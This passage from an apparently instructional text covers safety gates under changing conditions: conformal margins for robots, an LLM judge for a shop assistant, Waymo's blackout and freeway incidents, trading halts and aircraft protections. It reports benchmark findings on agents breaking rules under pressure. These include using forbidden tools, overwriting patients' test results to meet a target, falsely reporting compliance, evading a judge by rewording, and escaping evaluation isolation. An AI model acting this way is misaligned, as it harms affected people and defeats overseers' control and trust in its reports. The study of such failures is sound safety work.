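The delivery robot in the earlier example slides 1 m closer to a person each second on wet ground. If its filter predicts movement as a weighted sum of the requested movement and a constant 1, the weights on dry ground are 1 and 0. In the first second on wet ground, the robot requests 3 m and moves 4 m. In the next, it requests 2.2 m and moves 3.2 m. The best-fitting weights are now 1 and 1, so the filter allows for the slip from the third second on. The robot, which previously crossed the 5 m line at the seventh step, now stays outside it, provided it can back away when the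 slip alone would bring it too close.

The filter still made two wrong predictions before it adapted, which could be too many on a steeper slope or with a faster robot. Refitting also can't help if none of the filter's functions describes the change. With only these two functions, the filter would keep making wrong predictions if a damaged wheel pulled the robot to the left.

On standard simulated tasks, the adaptive shield led to fewer violations than other methods, including when the hidden parameters lay outside the training range, and it added only modest computing time. Its theory links prediction errors to bounds on the average cost rate, the long-run share of steps with a violation. Because these bounds limit only an average, the violations could still cluster in the first minutes on ice.

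### Why calibration fails after a shift

In its basic form, the adaptive shield's conformal safety margin holds only while errors are exchangeable, meaning the next error is equally likely to take any rank among the recorded errors. After conditions shift, new errors tend to rank among the largest.

Suppose a robot's errors on dry ground are spread evenly between 0 and 1 m. A margin of about 0.95 m then gives a failure rate of 5%. If wet ground adds 0.2 m to every error, those that would have been above 0.75 m now exceed the margin, and the failure rate rises to 25%. If wet ground adds 1 m, every error exceeds the margin.

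For a judge with a certified miss rate, Ray requires only that future violations be exchangeable with the violating examples in the calibration set. The shop's certificate would still hold if violating emails rose tenfold but looked the same as before, although ten times as many would get through. It would not hold for a new kind of violation, which the gate itself can cause, because an assistant that rewords its emails after each refusal produces violations unlike the calibration examples.

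Adaptive conformal prediction, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the threshold as results come in. A simple version changes the margin after every step:

new margin = old margin + η × (u − δ),

where δ is the target failure rate, η sets the size of the adjustment, and u is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't. With δ = 5% and η = 0.2 m, each failure raises the margin by 0.19 m and each success lowers it by 0.01 m. Adding up T updates gives

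share of failures = δ + (final margin − first margin) / (ηT).

If the errors have a maximum size, the margin can't keep growing, so the last term shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. This holds however the errors arise, even when conditions change. If wet ground adds 1 m to every error, the margin has to rise by about 1 m. Over 1,000 steps, the failure rate is then 5% + 1/(0.2 × 1,000) = 5.5%, or 55 failures instead of 50.

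However, the margin rises by a metre only after at least six failures, and these come soon after the robot reaches the wet ground. The formula also doesn't guarantee a 5% failure rate in every situation. If a tenth of the robot's steps are on wet ground, a 5% rate overall could mean no failures on dry ground and failures in half of the steps on wet ground.

The method requires feedback after each step on whether the margin was large enough. A robot can measure that within a second, but the shop may never learn of a leak that its judge missed. The owner therefore can't adapt the judge's threshold this way unless she regularly audits sent emails.

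### Language models under pressure

A deadline or a sales target can change how a language-model agent behaves even if its tools and rules stay the same. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a choice between a permitted tool and a forbidden one that did the same job. The permitted tool always returned an error. The researchers then sent up to 12 messages of rising pressure, for example about a deadline or a shortage of funds. On average, models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% with it. The rate under pressure ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

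The runs behind the two figures differ in their number of rounds as well as in pressure. A run with all the messages has up to 13 rounds in which the model can commit a violation, whereas a run without pressure has one. GPT-4o's rate rose from 4.7% to 46.1%, and 13 independent chances of 4.7% would give 46.5% (1 − 0.953¹³). The chances are unlikely to be independent, since a model that avoids a violation in one round will probably avoid one in the next. More than 90% of GPT-4o's violations also came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages had an effect, but the rise alone can't show how large it was.

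Smaller changes mattered too. When the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name, OpenAI's o4-mini used it in 59.3% of scenarios instead of 15.8%, although the warning about its consequences was the same. The shop should therefore repeat its tests even if the payment company only renames a tool.

There is some evidence that long runs weaken limits even without pressure messages. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, extended travel-planning tasks from the usual 10 to 20 steps to more than 50. Agents followed fewer of the rules in these longer tasks, and also when tools returned occasional errors. Compliance fell more for explicit requirements, such as a budget, than for common-sense ones.

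Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, did more to separate the effects of pressure and length. They built 97 office scenarios in which an agent could finish the job only by breaking a rule, such as paying a claim on hold for a fraud review. They ran each scenario with and without pressure to finish, in the form of instructions to see the task through and up to six reminders to keep going. The table shows the average share of tasks in which 12 open models broke the rule.

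| Where the agent found the rule | Without pressure to finish | With pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In a company document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In a control test, the harness sent the agent back to work with a notice that contained no instruction to finish. In 23 of 24 comparisons, violations didn't differ significantly from those in runs without pressure, so extra turns alone can't explain much of the rise. Half of the added violations happened before the first reminder, when the agent had only the initial instructions.

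Under pressure, violation rates for document rules ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. The agents had usually read the rule, since its text had appeared before the agent first used a work tool in 98.3% of these violations. This is a reason for the shop to write the refund rule into the assistant's instructions instead of leaving it in a manual for the assistant to look up.

Lee and colleagues also ran each scenario without a rule, to check whether the agent would do the work when it was allowed to. One small model often used no work tools, so some of its apparent obedience came from not attempting the work. They counted violations from tool logs and the final state of the data. The agent's own reports would have been unreliable evidence, since in a sample of 20 violations by Gemma 4 26B, the final report falsely claimed compliance in 12.

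The study didn't include closed models such as Claude or GPT-5.5. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), since updated with models from spring 2026, tests both. In one of its 40 scenarios, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model called the other 25 patients' test results data entry errors and overwrote them with qualifying values.

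The table shows the share of runs with a deliberate violation for four closed models and their predecessors.

| Model family | Earlier version | Spring 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (4.5, 4.7) | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT (5.1, 5.5) | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Gemini Pro (3.0, 3.1) | 55.6% | 43.8% |
| Grok (4.1, 4.20) | 40.0% | 62.8% |

Only the increases for GPT and Grok are clearly larger than chance. Claude had no violations in 80 runs, but that result is still compatible with failures in up to 8.8% of such scenarios. Every scenario contains a performance target, so the benchmark doesn't test how the models would behave without one. Language models judged the violations, and no human checked their judgments.

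These developers have since released newer models, so I would treat the table more as a reason to repeat the stress test whenever the model changes than as a ranking. A good score in one setting also may not carry over to another. Across the models, agents broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when preparing data for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when preparing nearly the same analysis for a grant renewal.

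### Detecting a shift in operation

A stress test covers only the changes that someone thought of, so the running system needs an alarm for the rest. Take the robot whose errors exceed its margin in 5% of steps on dry ground and 25% on slightly wet ground. Suppose it takes one step a second, and a program counts these failures in each block of 20 steps.

| Alarm threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect wet ground |
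|---|---|---|
| 5 failures in a block | 2 hours | 34 seconds |
| 6 failures in a block | 17 hours | 52 seconds |

The lower threshold detects the change 18 seconds sooner but sounds a false alarm several times a day. These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice one large error often follows another, so the designer should check the false-alarm rate against logs from dry ground.

The shop can't count its judge's misses, but it can watch for changes in the emails. Suppose the assistant sends 80 emails a day, about 4 of them in a language other than English, and the owner calibrated the judge on English examples. Twelve non-English emails in one day would happen by chance less than once in six years. That count would show that many emails now fall outside what the owner tested, but not that the judge has missed anything. She still needs audits because a new kind of leak in ordinary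 English wouldn't change the count.

### What to tighten, slow or hand over

The system's first response to an alarm shouldn't wait for a diagnosis. The owner or designer can decide that response in advance and have it affect only the actions that depend on the doubtful assumption.

| Response | Robot on wetter ground | Shop after an unexpected payout |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten | Raise the filter's minimum distance from 10 m to 15 m, which covers a slip of 2 m a second | Lower the daily refund budget |
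| Slow | Reduce the top speed | Hold refunds in a queue for an hour |
| Hand over | Let a remote operator drive, or stop somewhere safe | Have the owner approve each refund |

If the fault is in the units, the shop's assistant can keep looking up orders and answering questions, because neither involves an amount. If the fault is in the judge, refunds can continue and only the emails need review. Sending every call to the owner would delay work that the change doesn't affect.

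Tightening a limit helps only if it still measures the right thing. Because the tool counts in dollars, halving the gate's maximum refund would still let through a $2,000 payment for a $40 kettle. The owner has to stop refunds until she fixes the units. Likewise, raising the insulin shield's threshold from 80 to 90 would cover forecasts that are up to 20 too high, but it wouldn't help if the glucose sensor were wrong.

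The fallback needs the same stress test as the main system. A designer might choose a simple controller like the fixed-rule insulin shield for emergencies, but that shield often did worse than the policy it was meant to protect. A robot that brakes hard at every alarm may slide further on ice than one that slows gently. If testing shows that the fallback fails under the same change as the main system, the system should hand over to a person earlier, while there is still time to act.

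The system should require stronger evidence to return to normal than it did to raise the alarm, or it may switch back and forth between the two. The robot can collect 99 new errors in under two minutes and use them to set a new margin, provided the ground doesn't change again. The shop can test a repaired refund tool in a morning, but it may take years to collect enough real violations to certify its judge again. The owner should therefore keep reviewing the unfamiliar emails herself or stop the assistant from sending them.

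## How gates have performed under real stress

Real emergencies also test gates. One of the best-documented involved Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, on the day San Francisco lost much of its power.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. They sometimes also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The car then waits for an answer, which usually comes promptly, according to Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (2026). Waymo introduced these confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and they had worked in smaller outages.

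The design relied on few cars needing an answer at the same time. This held for the first few hours, but then requests surged. Over the whole day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also submitted on behalf of the city's emergency services.

| Time | Event |
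|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals fail |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way |
| 5:28 | City staff call Waymo's hotline to have that car moved |
| 5:43 | Dispatchers call about another car, which is blocking a fire crew's route |
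| 5:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold about the second car |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service, and city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the early hours, so the car at the substation may have stopped for another reason.

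Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car needed outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that heavy traffic and other drivers caused some of the stops. Even if all 1,593 had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than 23 for every 100 signals crossed. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a March 2026 city hearing, but that figure probably counts stops, not cars.

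The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stopped Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. It also thinks its count is too low, because staff were too busy to write reports.

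The hotline was the emergency procedure for dealing with a stuck car. Dispatchers called it 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had slowed the hotline too, so it failed at the same time as the gate. As at Knight Capital, there had been an earlier warning, when dispatchers made five calls during an emergency in June 2025 without an effective response and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

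### How the queue grew

Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote workers it has for each car, so this example uses an invented company. Its staff can answer 60 requests a minute, and its cars normally send 50 a minute but send 100 during a blackout. The queue then grows by 40 a minute, so after 30 minutes 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 1,200/60 = 20 minutes to reach the front. This delay builds up even if every answer is correct and the staff work as fast as ever.

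When requests fall back to 50 a minute, the staff can shorten the queue by only 10 a minute, so they need two hours to clear it. A backlog like this may help explain why reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo suspended its service.

A queue can also generate more requests. Smith noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, and suggested that poor handling of requests could make delays spiral. If every 100 waiting cars block others that send two extra requests a minute, 500 waiting cars would add 10 requests a minute, which is all the spare capacity the staff have on a normal day. Once more than 500 cars are waiting, the queue keeps growing even if the lights come back on. In the example, the queue reaches 500 cars in about 11 minutes. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began.

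The order in which staff answer requests also matters. A car in front of an ambulance waits 20 minutes, like any other car, if staff answer requests in the order they arrive, but only about a second if they answer that car first. Answering it first makes everyone else wait one second longer.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, which should let it act sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. If this halved the invented company's requests to 50 a minute, no queue would form. Waymo also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

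Marking a region loosens the gate, since cars will cross more dark junctions without remote confirmation. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they can do so safely, although remote workers presumably confirmed some of them.

None of these measures changes what a car does while it waits. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for one car on a quiet street, but not for hundreds of cars in a city full of emergency vehicles. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a lane of traffic, where a human driver wouldn't, may not deserve to be classed as highly automated. It would be better for the car to pull over if it gets no answer within a set time and can find a safe place.

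San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and exercises to test them. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings called for regulation of how companies use remote staff. California has since set standards for these workers. Its new rules also let emergency officials close an area to driverless cars, and any car already inside has to leave, Sierra Daily News reports. A car waiting for an answer from remote staff may be unable to leave unless its request gets priority.

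### California's freeway ban

Waymo's cars stood still for too long in the blackout, but on freeways some kept going when they should have stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes 13 cases in April and May 2026. Six cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking a ramp as closed for construction. Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes on a single day.

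The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The second fault resembles a penalty that is too small. Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated the software on 3,871 cars. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June.

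After the repair, at least eight similar incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Waymo changed the software again on 6 November, but a few days later three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. The rate may still have fallen after June, but we can't tell from the incident counts without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period.

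Also on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and incursions that had continued despite earlier fixes (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said the incident in the construction zone on Highway 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. It then paused freeway rides in other states too.

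Before its cars can return to freeways, Waymo has to show that they can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Until then, the ban keeps them off freeways whether or not they can recognise a cone. Waymo had used a similar measure itself that spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that some cars slowed for flooded lanes on fast roads but didn't stop. While engineers worked on a repair, the company tightened the weather limits on where and when its cars could drive.

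Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The hand-signal fault was similar to one in an earlier recall, in which cars stopped for school buses but set off again before the buses had switched off their flashing lights (NHTSA, 2025, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*). In both cases the cars could recognise a reason to stop, but the check didn't hold until that reason had gone.

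### The crash record

Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less common.

This is the company's own analysis, but an independent study supports it. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers.

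The crash record and the freeway ban are compatible. A car that delays an ambulance, or drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone, adds nothing to the crash count. The record also ends before the autumn incidents. It averages over hundreds of millions of miles, so one bad evening in one city barely affects it. The record is strong evidence that the cars are safer in ordinary traffic, but it can't show how they will behave in another blackout.

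### Trading halts in China and the United States

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, gates that halt all trading when a share index has fallen by a set percentage, to give people time to think before they sell more. But traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, and their selling can push the index to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China introduced a circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of trading, and again on 7 January, when the whole session, including the halt, lasted less than half an hour. The authorities suspended the breaker that evening. The China Securities Regulatory Commission said the breaker had produced a magnet effect.

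The US circuit breaker halts trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7%, does so again at 13%, and closes the market for the day at 20%. The 7% threshold tripped on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index never fell as far as 13%, although it ended 16 March down 12%. A working group of exchanges and other market participants reported in 2021 that the breaker had worked as intended and had calmed the market, and recommended keeping the thresholds.

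The gap between thresholds may partly explain the difference. Once China's market reopened, a further fall of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so a fund that needed cash that afternoon had a strong reason to sell immediately. In the United States, the second threshold was six points further down and triggered only another short halt.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how the prospect of a trading halt can make one more likely. In the model, traders hold different beliefs, and those most willing to own shares sell some of them as a halt approaches, because they won't be able to sell during it. Prices fall and become more volatile near the threshold, so they are more likely to reach it.

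Evidence from real markets is mixed on whether the prospect of a halt speeds up selling. After two halts on 27 October 1997, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission reported that fear of the second halt had sped up selling after the first. The working group saw no comparable problem in March 2020. China's two days are weak evidence on their own, because investors were also worried about the economy and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. A falling market would have moved towards the threshold anyway, and there is no way to observe the same day without the breaker. The effect seems real under some designs, but these few days aren't enough to establish how large it usually is.

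### Automatic protection in aircraft

The clearest successes come from fighter jets. In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, the system rolls it upright, pulls it up and then returns control to the pilot.

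In May 2016 a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona. The F-16 dived faster than the speed of sound, and its automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out at about 4,400 feet (1,300 m). The system has saved more than ten pilots in all. These cases are unusually good evidence that a gate works, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died without it.

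The automatic ground collision avoidance system relies on accurate data about the aircraft's position and the height of the ground. It must also avoid false alarms, because pilots who train close to the ground would switch off a system that kept taking over. Swihart, Barfield and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design, Integration, & Flight Test*, report that the designers ranked avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions. The system therefore acts at the last moment.

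Airliners have a different gate, called flight-envelope protection. On an Airbus A330 in normal operation, the computers block commands that would make the aircraft stall. A stall happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The computers need reliable readings of airspeed and of that angle to prevent one.

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board, after ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the computers switched to a mode without stall protection. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its 2012 report that a pilot then pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled.

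The airspeed readings had recovered within about a minute, but the protection stayed off for the rest of the flight. The stall warning added to the confusion because it stopped when the measured airspeed fell so low that the computers rejected the data, and came back when the nose dropped and the speed rose. A pilot could therefore hear the warning start just as he correctly lowered the nose. Airlines replaced the type of sensor involved, and the BEA called for more training in flying by hand at high altitude.

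Keeping the protection on with bad data can also be dangerous. In October 2008, a faulty unit on Qantas Flight 72, another A330, sent false spikes in the angle-of-attack reading. The computers responded by pushing the nose down twice in level flight. At least 119 people were injured, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2011 report, and Airbus changed how its computers filter such spikes. The two flights needed opposite responses to bad data, so neither switching the protection off nor keeping it on is safe for every sensor fault.

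### Surges, lost inputs and reactions

Waymo's gate depended on people who answered one request at a time, and its workload grew with the emergency. The US circuit breaker applies one rule to the whole market, so more sellers don't mean more decisions. When a gate does need people, its designer has to plan for many requests with a common cause. If a courier loses a van full of the shop's parcels, the owner might get 300 emails to approve in one morning, which would take her two and three-quarter hours at 33 seconds each. She should decide beforehand which emails to review first and what to send customers while they wait. A fixed message with no personal data would need no approval.

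When a gate loses an input, its behavior matters both during the loss and after the input returns. The protection on Flight 447 was designed to switch off when the airspeed readings failed, but it stayed off after they returned. After an outage of the order database, the owner can check the refund gate for the same fault by submitting a test refund that the gate should block.

People change their behaviour in response to a gate, as traders do when they sell ahead of a trading halt. Agents can too, and in July 2026 some agents under evaluation got outside the isolation meant to contain them. Simulated stress tests that replay recorded behaviour can miss such reactions. A test of a new refund limit should therefore include someone who knows the limit and tries to get round it, and a staff member who can override it and has forty customers waiting.
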